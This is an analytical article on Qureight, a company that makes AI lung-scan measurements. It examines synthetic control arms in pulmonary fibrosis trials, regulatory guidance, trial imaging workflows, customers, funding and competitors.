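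FVC measurements can also differ because staff in a trial follow one protocol for breathing tests, while practice varies between hospitals. In a trial without a placebo group, patients also know they are taking the drug and may blow harder. Thillai told Foster that Qureight removes poor or incomplete records and checks that FVC declines at similar rates in its different datasets. The check can expose a faulty dataset, but it can't correct for a difference between people who join trials and people who don't.

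Peter George of Brainomix told Proch that it is difficult to model a placebo group accurately because IPF progresses at such different rates that patient groups can differ between trials even with similar entry criteria.

Placebo groups can differ widely, even between Phase 3 trials. In TETON-1, a trial of inhaled treprostinil, the median loss on placebo was 196.2 millilitres over 52 weeks, according to ConsultantLive. In ZEPHYRUS-1, the pamrevlumab trial, the average loss on placebo was 330 millilitres over 48 weeks. If TETON-1's placebo group were compared with ZEPHYRUS-1's, placebo would appear to have reduced the loss by 134 millilitres, slightly more than the 130.1 by which treprostinil reduced it compared with placebo in TETON-1. Much of this gap probably comes from other drugs, since more than three-quarters of the TETON-1 patients took nintedanib, pirfenidone or both, and most of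 those in ZEPHYRUS-1 took neither. Comparing a median with an average may add to it. Analysts could match patients on their use of these drugs, but not on causes they don't know about.

### Three ways to use past patients

In the most radical design, everyone in the trial takes the drug, and researchers compare them only with past patients. This spares the most people from placebo, but patients are no longer randomly assigned to treatment.

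A hybrid trial adds past patients to a small randomised placebo group. FDA officials quoted in Citeline's *External Control Arms* said that past trial data could make randomised trials smaller or let more participants receive the drug, but should not replace randomisation where it is feasible. Thillai seems to agree, telling Foster that synthetic arms "are not intended to fully replace enrolled control patients". That is more cautious than his company's announcement about AP01, which described using a synthetic arm "in place of a human placebo group".

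Researchers running a hybrid trial can check whether the past patients fared like the randomised placebo patients, and give the past patients less weight if they didn't. But with only 50 people in each group, this check would detect a 50-millilitre gap about one time in six.

Researchers can also use past patients to train a model that predicts how each participant would do on placebo, then run a fully randomised trial and adjust each participant's result for the prediction. The American company Unlearn sells such predictions as digital twins, which fits Bertolini's definition. If the predictions correlate at r with the actual outcomes, the adjustment leaves 1 − r² of the variance, so the trial needs fewer patients. Poor predictions reduce the number of patients needed by less, but they don't favour the drug, because the model uses only baseline data and treats both groups alike. The European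 Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified Unlearn's method in 2022, according to Drug Target Review.

The table compares the designs for a drug trial that has 100 treated patients and would ordinarily need 100 more on placebo. The last column shows how often a useless drug would seem to work if past patients had the hidden difference of 50 millilitres. The figures for the prediction-adjusted trial are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5.

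| Design | Placebo patients | Placebo patients spared | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomised trial | 100 | 0 | 2.5% |
| No placebo group, 100 past patients | 0 | 100 | 29% |
| Hybrid, 50 past patients | 50 | 50 | 11% |
| Randomised trial adjusted for predictions | 60 | 40 | 2.5% |

Only the prediction-adjusted trial needs fewer placebo patients while keeping the full protection of randomisation. A hybrid trial keeps that protection when comparing treated patients with its own placebo patients, but not when comparing them with past patients. Predictions may reduce the number of placebo patients less in IPF, because the varied disease courses that George described are hard to predict. With a correlation of 0.3, the trial would need 84 placebo patients instead of 100. Many trials already adjust for baseline FVC, which provides part of the benefit.

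*The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a 2024 review by Spagnolo and Maher, cites the Phase 2 trial of nerandomilast to support adding outside controls to randomised IPF trials. In that trial, among patients already on an antifibrotic, FVC rose by 2.7 millilitres on nerandomilast and fell by 59.2 millilitres on placebo, according to Evaluate's *Still plenty of hopefuls in lung fibrosis* (2023). Boehringer Ingelheim still used a fully randomised design for Phase 3, and AJMC (2025) reports that the drug significantly slowed the decline in FVC.

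### Tests in lung fibrosis

*External Control Arms in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Swaminathan, Snyder and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative published test of this method in IPF. It replaced the placebo group of a completed Phase 2 trial of the drug BMS-986020 with patients from outside the trial, using propensity weights. In the actual trial, FVC fell at a rate of 32.7 millilitres over 26 weeks on the drug and 130.1 on placebo, a difference of 97.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 24.6 to 170.2).

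The estimated benefit fell within that interval when the outside patients came from the placebo groups of older trials, but not when they came from a patient registry or hospital records. The registry and hospital patients had declined more slowly than the real placebo group, so the drug appeared to save less than 24.6 millilitres, at most about a quarter of the randomised estimate. A company relying on that comparison might have abandoned a drug that had done well against placebo.

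Spagnolo and Maher point to a difference in treatment as a likely reason. The older trials took place before regulators approved pirfenidone and nintedanib, and the BMS-986020 trial excluded people taking them, but most of the registry and hospital patients had taken one of the drugs. That difference may have mattered more than the use of hospital records. Maher has received consultancy or speaker fees from Qureight, among many other companies.

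Qureight avoided this mismatch for AP01 by choosing past patients who had not taken an antifibrotic. But if their records date from after the drugs became available, these patients could be unusual in other ways. Some may have been too frail for the drugs, and others may have had disease too mild to need them.

FVC fell significantly less over 48 weeks in people on the 100 mg dose of AP01 than in the matched past patients, although Qureight's announcement doesn't give the size of the difference. *Inhaled pirfenidone (AP01) forced vital capacity (FVC) data from the ATLAS study* (2023) had already compared that dose, taken twice a day, with placebo groups from three past trials and found a significant benefit each time. The agreement is encouraging because past placebo groups worked well in Swaminathan and colleagues' test. However, all the AP01 comparisons use the same treated patients, who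 knew what they were taking.

Vicore Pharma used Qureight's platform in a similar way for buloxibutid. Its Phase 2a trial, AIR, had no placebo group and gave the drug to patients who had not taken an antifibrotic. The past patients came from a database of more than 10,000 people with IPF, according to Vicore Pharma's *Vicore Announces Presentations at the European Respiratory Society Congress 2025* (2025). Clinical Trials Arena reports that Qureight's platform generated 20,000 control groups, which led to 408 matched controls for 48 treated patients. Over 36 weeks, FVC rose by an average of 23.2 millilitres on buloxibutid and fell by 114.8 in the controls. MedPath's *Vicore Pharma's Buloxibutid Shows Superior Anti-Fibrotic Activity for IPF Treatment* (2025) gives a P value of 0.0025 for the comparison.

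The difference of 138 millilitres would be remarkable if the drug caused all of it, since treprostinil's advantage was smaller after a full year. But in May 2024 Vicore reported an average rise of 216 millilitres at 36 weeks, more than nine times the later figure for the same trial. Clinical Trials Arena calls the trend similar and doesn't explain the gap. The earlier average may have covered only people who were still in the trial at 36 weeks, which would have raised it if those who got worse had left.

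A randomised trial will soon test the result. Vicore Pharma's *Vicore's Phase 2b ASPIRE Trial of Buloxibutid in IPF* (2026) reports that an independent committee recommended in October that the 378-patient trial continue unchanged. The recommendation followed a planned futility check, meant to stop trials with little chance of success. Results are due in mid-2027. The fairest comparison with the synthetic control arm would be the difference from placebo at 36 weeks in patients taking no other antifibrotic. If that difference is close to 138 millilitres, the case for Qureight's method will be much stronger.

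### What regulators accept

The main American document is the FDA's 2023 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials*. In a passage that Unlearn quotes, the FDA says that in many situations an outside control group is unlikely to show credibly that a drug works. It tells companies to choose a more suitable design in those cases, "regardless of the prevalence of disease". The rarity of a disease such as IPF therefore doesn't automatically justify leaving out the placebo group.

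mishenmed (2026), in *FDA Guidance Explained*, a blog summary of the guidance, says that companies should choose the outside patients and finish the analysis plan before the trial enrols anyone. The FDA discourages them from looking for a comparison group after they know how the treated patients did. Avalyn commissioned its analysis for a completed study, and Vicore presented its synthetic control arm a year after releasing the AIR results. Both analyses can help a company decide whether to run another trial, but they would be weak support for an application for approval. Avalyn's chief executive, Lyn Baranowski, told Foster that the company had not submitted the approach to regulators.

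The FDA has also clarified how companies can use patient data with names and other identifying details removed. Drug Discovery News suggests that this could make outside control groups easier to build. Companies would still have to document where the data came from and how they checked it.

In Europe, the EMA calls randomised trials the gold standard but accepts that outside controls can support conclusions about a drug's effects in some situations. It held a workshop on outside controls in November 2025. The EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) scheduled discussion of a draft reflection paper for the fourth quarter of 2026, followed by three months of public consultation. Adoption was expected by the second quarter of 2027. According to RAPS, the finished paper will define outside controls, which have no standard definition, and set minimum requirements for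 their use.

### Qureight's analysis of rentosertib

Qureight has also used past patients to support a drug whose trial did have a placebo group. The drug, rentosertib, comes from Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drug targets and design molecules. Its Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to one of three doses or placebo for 12 weeks. The primary endpoint was safety. Insilico Medicine reports that FVC rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

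Each group had only about 18 people, so these averages are uncertain. AJMC reports 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 millilitres for placebo. These imply an interval of roughly −10 to 250 millilitres for the difference between the groups, which includes zero, or no effect.

Qureight (2025) measured the patients' first scans and found no statistically significant differences in disease severity between the groups. It then compared the patients with clinical data on its platform and called the patients "fully representative of global IPF populations". The company said these findings suggested that the positive results "will be replicated in larger IPF populations".

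The findings don't support that prediction. With 18 patients per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.93 standard deviations. The standard deviation of fibrosis volume in Qureight's 2024 study was about 0.3 litres, so if the groups differed by an average of 0.14 litres of scar, the test would miss it about seven times in ten. Even if the scans were perfectly balanced, one group could by chance contain more people whose disease was about to get worse.

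If rentosertib works, the patients' similarity to others around the world is a reason to expect it to work elsewhere too. The comparison can't show that the drug works, and similar scans don't mean that patients elsewhere take the same other medicines. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said more narrowly in the same announcement that the patients were comparable with other groups in disease state.

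In their review, Spagnolo and Maher describe a 12-week Phase 2a trial of ziritaxestat, another IPF drug, in 23 patients. FVC fell less on the drug than on placebo. Two Phase 3 trials then enrolled 1,306 people but stopped early because the drug didn't slow the decline and more patients died on it than on placebo. Spagnolo and Maher attribute the failure partly to an interaction with nintedanib that researchers discovered only after Phase 3 had begun. Comparing patients' first scans could not have revealed this interaction.

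A few extreme results can also mislead. In the Phase 2 trial of zinpentraxin alfa, two of the three patients with the steepest FVC decline, each losing at a rate of more than 2,000 millilitres a year, were on placebo. When researchers later removed the three outliers, the apparent benefit disappeared. Insilico ran a similar check on rentosertib, excluding one placebo patient and one on a lower dose whose FVC had changed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of the trial. In a group of 18, a 600-millilitre error in one person shifts the average by 33 millilitres.

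The Phase 2a trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said that the groups were relatively small and that larger studies would have to validate the findings. Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional". The double-blind trial will randomly assign 320 patients to rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks, and Insilico expects the first results by December 2029.

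## The trial-imaging business: services, customers, money and rivals

Drug companies pay imaging contract research organizations (CROs) to collect a trial's scans from dozens of hospitals and make sure they are usable. This has to happen before Qureight can measure the scans or match the trial's patients with past ones. The work is much less novel than building a foundation model, but it gives Qureight regular contact with customers who might also buy its measurements.

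### From the hospital to the locked record

An imaging CRO first prepares two documents, according to Banook, a contractor that works in many diseases. The imaging manual covers hospital approval, how staff should take scans, and quality control. The imaging review charter sets out which specialists will read the scans, how and when. In a lung-fibrosis trial, the manual might set a maximum slice thickness and require staff to have each patient practise the deep breath before the scan.

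Hospital staff then need training and an account. Keosys, another imaging CRO, provides both before a hospital can upload anything to its platform. Suppose the 71-year-old man who wants to join a Phase 3 trial has just had his scan. Along with the images, the files contain his name, date of birth and hospital number. Software replaces these details with a trial code, so his hospital can still match the result to him but the person reading the scan doesn't know who he is. Automated checks confirm that the hospital has sent the right images, and a person may look for blurring or a missing lung base. If the scan fails these checks, the CRO has to ask for a better copy or, at worst, another scan.

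A specialist with no connection to the hospital then reads the scan and decides whether it meets the trial's entry rules. The CRO sends the decision to the hospital, which can enrol the man if he also passes the other tests. For large late-stage trials, the Image Analysis Group offers two readers per scan and a process for settling their disagreements, according to PharmaSource.

Throughout the trial, the CRO records every result and any change to it, including who made the change and when. The Image Analysis Group's system follows 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's rules for electronic records and signatures. When the last scans are in, the CRO locks the data so that nobody can alter them before the analysis. Regulators can later trace each number back to an image.

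Most of this is standard. Collective Minds' *How to Optimize Medical Imaging Workflows in Clinical Trials* describes much the same sequence, and the University of Edinburgh's *SMARTIS* service offers accounts for trial centres, quality checks, secure archiving and remote reading. Deakin and Sabanci Dinçer say Qureight's platform covers every step from receiving and anonymising the data to central reads. To stand out, Qureight has to be faster than other contractors or better at measuring lungs.

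### What a 48-hour decision can save

The tool that reportedly cuts imaging decisions from about two weeks to 48 hours is called Workflow, according to a Tech Funding News article reprinted in *Qureight*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify. The figure probably covers the time from uploading a scan to deciding on eligibility. Neither that article nor The Next Web names the trials behind the figure, explains when timing starts and stops, or mentions scans that fail the quality check. A cut that large is plausible if files in an ordinary trial sit unopened for most of the two weeks.

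Each patient would get a decision 12 days sooner, but these savings don't add up across a trial because many patients wait at the same time. The ASPIRE trial of buloxibutid, which uses Qureight's platform, follows each patient for 52 weeks. If a trial like this takes 18 months to enrol, it lasts about 130 weeks from the first enrolment to the last visit. Enrolling the last patient 12 days earlier shortens it by 1.3%. Faster reading of the final scans might save another 12 days, but only if the breathing tests and other records were ready by then. In a 12-week trial that enrols for six months, 12 days is about 4.5% of its length from first enrolment to last visit.

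Faster decisions may help more by keeping patients from dropping out. Suppose one in 20 suitable candidates gives up or becomes too ill during a two-week wait. To enrol ASPIRE's 378 patients, the company would have to find about 398. At 21 a month, the extra 20 would take almost another month. If a 48-hour decision kept most of these people, that would save more time than the 12 days cut from the wait. It would also make patients' other screening tests less likely to expire and need repeating.

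None of this shortens the 52 weeks of follow-up, which make up 40% of the time in the example. To do that, Qureight would need an endpoint that shows a drug's effect earlier, and it has not yet demonstrated one that does so better than FVC.

### Customers and collaborators

A drug company can appear among Qureight's partners without having hired the firm to handle scans from a trial. The clearest evidence of trial work is an announcement that names the trial and includes the drug company.

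Vicore Pharma meets that standard. Health Tech World reported that in February 2025 Vicore and Qureight jointly announced the use of Qureight's platform in the ASPIRE trial, whose primary endpoint is FVC. Vicore had used the platform before. Thillai told Nowshin that in a 2023 trial Qureight could "effectively predict" which patients would do well on the drug, but he gave no figures.

Mediar Therapeutics chose Qureight in 2026 for a Phase 2 trial of MTX-474 in diffuse cutaneous systemic sclerosis, an immune disease that scars the skin and often the lungs. The announcement, published by One Nucleus, describes roles for Lung8, Air8 and Vascul8 and includes confirmation of the arrangement from Mediar's chief medical officer, Jeff Bornstein. The trial is a useful test for Qureight because the disease can affect airways and vessels as well as cause scarring, so the tools can measure more than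 they could in a trial concerned only with fibrosis.

Avalyn, which commissioned the comparison with past patients for AP01, is also using Qureight in its MIST trial in progressive pulmonary fibrosis, a group of diseases in which scarring keeps spreading. Avalyn's chief medical officer, Howard Lazarus, said in Health Tech World's *Qureight and Avalyn launch strategic partnership in progressive pulmonary fibrosis* that the software would measure changes in fibrosis volume "more sensitively". Calluna Pharma chose Qureight for AURORA, a Phase 2 trial of CAL101 in IPF. Qureight's work on that trial includes supporting enrolment and measuring scans, according to Drug Discovery News' *AI-powered 3D imaging to accelerate development of new IPF therapy* (2025).

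Small companies have a strong reason to buy extra measurements. Thillai told Nowshin that a company might spend $20 million on a small trial before deciding whether to invest $100 million in the next one. Scans that helped it avoid one bad decision would save far more than they cost, although the pamrevlumab trials show that encouraging scans can also lead to an expensive failure.

In October 2026 the list gained a Phase 3 trial, Celea Therapeutics' SURPASS-IPF. Celea, a start-up created by PureTech whose backers include RA Capital and Leaps by Bayer, raised $180 million in July, according to Wu's *A PureTech startup banks $180M for a new IPF drug* (2026). Celea is developing deupirfenidone, a modified form of pirfenidone. The trial will compare the two drugs directly in about 1,100 adults, nearly three times as many as in ASPIRE, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Celea Therapeutics Doses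 First Patient in Global Phase 3 SURPASS-IPF Trial* (2026).

With two equal groups, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.17. Celea needs so many people because both groups take an active drug, so the difference between them is likely to be small. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy and Safety of LYT-100 (Deupirfenidone)* lists assessing lung function and safety as the main purpose. Qureight's scans are therefore more likely to help with eligibility and supporting evidence than to determine whether deupirfenidone succeeds.

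The evidence is thinner for the two largest companies, AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb. AstraZeneca has publicly confirmed a research collaboration. Maria Belvisi, who headed its early respiratory and immunology research, told Digital Health in 2023 that Qureight's technology would help create new endpoints and improve patient selection for trials. BusinessCloud also lists AstraZeneca among Qureight's collaborations and research partnerships. The Next Web reports that Qureight "already runs trials" for both companies, but it cites Tech Funding News, and the reprinted version of that article reports only that Qureight "works with" them.

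Neither article names a Bristol Myers Squibb trial or describes what Qureight does for the company. Bristol Myers Squibb ran ALOFT-IPF, the large trial of admilparant, but the articles don't connect Qureight with it. Another article on Simplify also names Daiichi Sankyo, but no trial. Qureight's funding release names no customers. In 2022, Cambridge Judge Business School listed Takeda, Galapagos and Roche as users of the platform, but the 2026 announcements don't mention them. The NHS trusts that exchange data for use of the platform are data partners, so their use of it isn't evidence of sales to drug companies.

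### How much Qureight has raised

The table compares the share issues listed in CompTrack's *Qureight Limited*, which copies data from the UK company register, with the amounts that Qureight and others announced.

| Round | Announced | Shares on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, February 2022 | £1.5m | £1.54m, December 2021 |
| CMS Ventures, seed | £0.5m ($637,000) | – |
| Series A, April 2024 | $8.5m | £6.75m, March 2024 |
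| C1 shares | – | £2.00m, March 2026 |
| Series B, July 2026 | $20m (£15m) | – |

Playfair Capital led the 2022 round, when Qureight had ten full-time employees besides its founders, and Hargreave Hale AIM VCT led the Series A. Reported amounts for the Series A differ because they are in different currencies. Nowshin gives $8.5 million, EU-Startups' *Cambridge-based Qureight raises €8 million Series A to accelerate drug development* (2024) gives €8 million, and UKTN's *Qureight closes £15m round to scale AI imaging platform* (2026) gives £6.8 million. Most accounts of the company's funding leave out the investment by CMS Ventures, reported in Nordic 9's *Qureight raises £500K from CMS Ventures*.

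Reported funding totals differ for similar reasons. Tech.eu reports more than €27 million, and Simplify reports $31.1 million over four rounds. Rounds of $20 million, $8.5 million, $637,000 and about $2 million (the £1.5 million seed round) add up to Simplify's total, which matches Tech.eu's at about $1.15 to the euro.

The C1 shares could be a separate investment or an early part of the Series B, as Hagen Hoferichter points out in an analysis that Simplify reprints. If they were separate, the total would be nearer $34 million. Qureight sold 14,757 of them at £135.53 each, compared with £74 to £80 for the shares it sold in March 2024. Multiplying the C1 price by the 268,128 shares that existed at the time gives about £36 million, but this is only a rough guide to the company's value because the C1 shares have better rights than the others. Qureight has not disclosed a valuation for the Series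 B.

If the company is sold or closed, C1 shareholders get their £2 million back after its debts are paid but before the owners of the older A and B shares receive anything. Hoferichter also found that Qureight had granted HSBC Innovation Banking four charges, or legal claims on the company's assets, two in February 2026 and two in June. The filings don't give the size of any loan, and several charges can cover a single loan. The charges put the bank ahead of every shareholder, but they are not a sign of trouble, because young companies often borrow this way.

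### The choice of Molten

Molten turned Qureight down two years before leading its Series B, according to The Next Web, which doesn't give the reason. Since that rejection, Qureight has announced work on several named trials, which may have made it a safer investment. In 2026 three investors sent term sheets (proposed investment terms) within six weeks. Qureight declined American offers and chose a London fund. Inga Deakin of Molten and Anna Salim of Hargreave Hale joined the board.

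Deakin and Sabanci Dinçer say the company's science and the size of its market attracted them. Molten's chief executive, Ben Wilkinson, also makes a broader case for investing in companies like this one, arguing that British and European start-ups too often lack the money to grow into global companies. Without the terms of the rejected offers, outsiders can't tell whether Qureight gave up a higher price to stay with a London investor.

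Qureight planned to reach 100 staff by December 2026. It had 60 in August, when it announced its London office, so it needed to hire about ten people a month. It had added 45 in the previous two years. If each employee cost £90,000 a year, including office space and computing, 100 staff would cost £9 million, and the £15 million from the Series B would last about 20 months without other income. The company had £5.08 million in the bank at the end of 2024, but the register data don't include its turnover. How long the new money lasts will depend heavily on sales of trial services, because the foundation model can't earn anything until it becomes a product.

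### The $27.5 billion market

The Next Web says Qureight is pursuing a market that is forecast to reach $27.5 billion by 2030. The number comes from Thillai, who said in Qureight's funding release (2026) that the "global lung and heart clinical trials market" would reach that size, growing by 6.9% a year over the next six years. He didn't name the forecaster. Six years from July 2026 would end in 2032, so the forecast probably dates from 2024 and starts from a market of about $18.4 billion.

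As Thillai describes it, the figure covers lung and heart trials as a whole. Most of the cost of a trial goes on things Qureight doesn't sell, such as hospital visits, drug supplies, laboratory tests and site monitoring. For imaging alone, Mordor Intelligence, cited in another article on Simplify, forecasts that the market for trials in all diseases will grow from $1.32 billion in 2025 to $2.04 billion in 2031. That growth rate implies about $1.9 billion in 2030, or 7% of Thillai's figure, and much of it would come from cancer and other diseases.

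Nowshin reported a forecast of $92 billion for all clinical trials by 2030, so Thillai's $27.5 billion for lung and heart trials would be about 30% of the total. If those trials also accounted for 30% of spending on trial imaging, their share would be roughly $570 million. The three forecasts may be based on different market definitions, and the real share could be well above or below 30%, but an imaging company's market is clearly a small fraction of $27.5 billion.

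In 2024 Qureight described its market more narrowly, and EU-Startups reported an initial market of $6.8 billion for "clinical trial imaging analysis and data curation" in lung and heart disease. That is still more than three times Mordor's 2031 forecast for imaging in every disease, so either most of it would have to be data curation or the two estimates differ greatly in what counts as imaging. Qureight could also earn revenue from other parts of a trial's budget. For example, a drug company that recruits fewer placebo patients might spend some of the savings on a synthetic control arm.

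### Rivals in lung imaging

The Next Web calls Brainomix, from Oxford, Qureight's closest European rival. The two overlap in clinical trials, although The Next Web distinguishes them by customer, with Brainomix selling to hospitals and Qureight working inside trials. Brainomix's *Vision to Precision* promotes its e-Lung software to doctors who want to follow a patient's disease over several scans, and also advertises the software's use in the INBUILD trial. AuntMinnie's *Brainomix touts e-Lung software clinical study results* reports that e-Lung used a weighted reticulovascular score, which combines the net-like lines of scarring with blood vessels, in the tralokinumab trial. Brainomix has also analysed the same taladegib scans as Qureight.

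Selling to hospitals could help Brainomix win trial work. A hospital that already runs e-Lung could use it to look for suitable patients, and doctors could keep using the same measurement if the drug reached the market. Qureight's advantage is that it can collect and read a drug company's scans as well as provide its own measurements, so the company deals with one contractor instead of two.

MedQIA, an imaging contract research organisation, is the commercial partner of the UCLA group behind the quantitative lung fibrosis (QLF) score. It competes with Qureight most directly in fibrosis. A drug company that uses QLF can compare its results with existing QLF figures for nintedanib and pamrevlumab, while Qureight's measure, Fibr8, has little trial history for comparison.

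Fluidda may be a stronger rival in asthma than in fibrosis. Its method requires a second scan, taken after the patient breathes out. That scan is a burden in a trial that needs only scar volume, but in asthma it can reveal trapped air. Qureight's ability to use ordinary scans is worth less in asthma trials, because those scans lack some of the information the drug company wants.

Large general contractors such as Clario and ICON can handle imaging in many diseases, and a drug company may already employ them for other parts of its trials. They can compete without the best lung software because they can collect the scans themselves and license a specialist's algorithm, or develop their own, as the Image Analysis Group has done with its AI-based analysis. Qureight could lose the work of handling scans to such a contractor and still sell the contractor its measurements, but it would then have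 less control over the scans and less contact with the drug company.

### If competitors can use a chest model too

A general chest model would help Qureight most if rivals had nothing similar. But if the licences allow commercial use, competitors could start from CT-FM or JECT and spend their money on labelled scans. If Qureight and its rivals both cut development from a year to two months, drug companies would get more choice and perhaps lower prices, but Qureight would gain no lasting lead.

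Qureight's own model could still be better for trials if drug companies let the company train it on their patients' repeat scans, which could help it detect small changes over time. Others would also find it hard to copy expert outlines of mucus plugs or damaged airways, or tests showing that measurements stay stable when the same patient is scanned twice.

Trial contracts give established tools some protection. A company that measures its Phase 2 scans with Fibr8 will use the result to set the size of its Phase 3 trial, and changing software would require remeasuring the Phase 2 scans. A rival with a slightly better model may therefore have to wait for the next drug. This favours UCLA and Brainomix as well as Qureight in fibrosis, but it could equally keep Qureight out of asthma and bronchiectasis, where it has no disease model yet.
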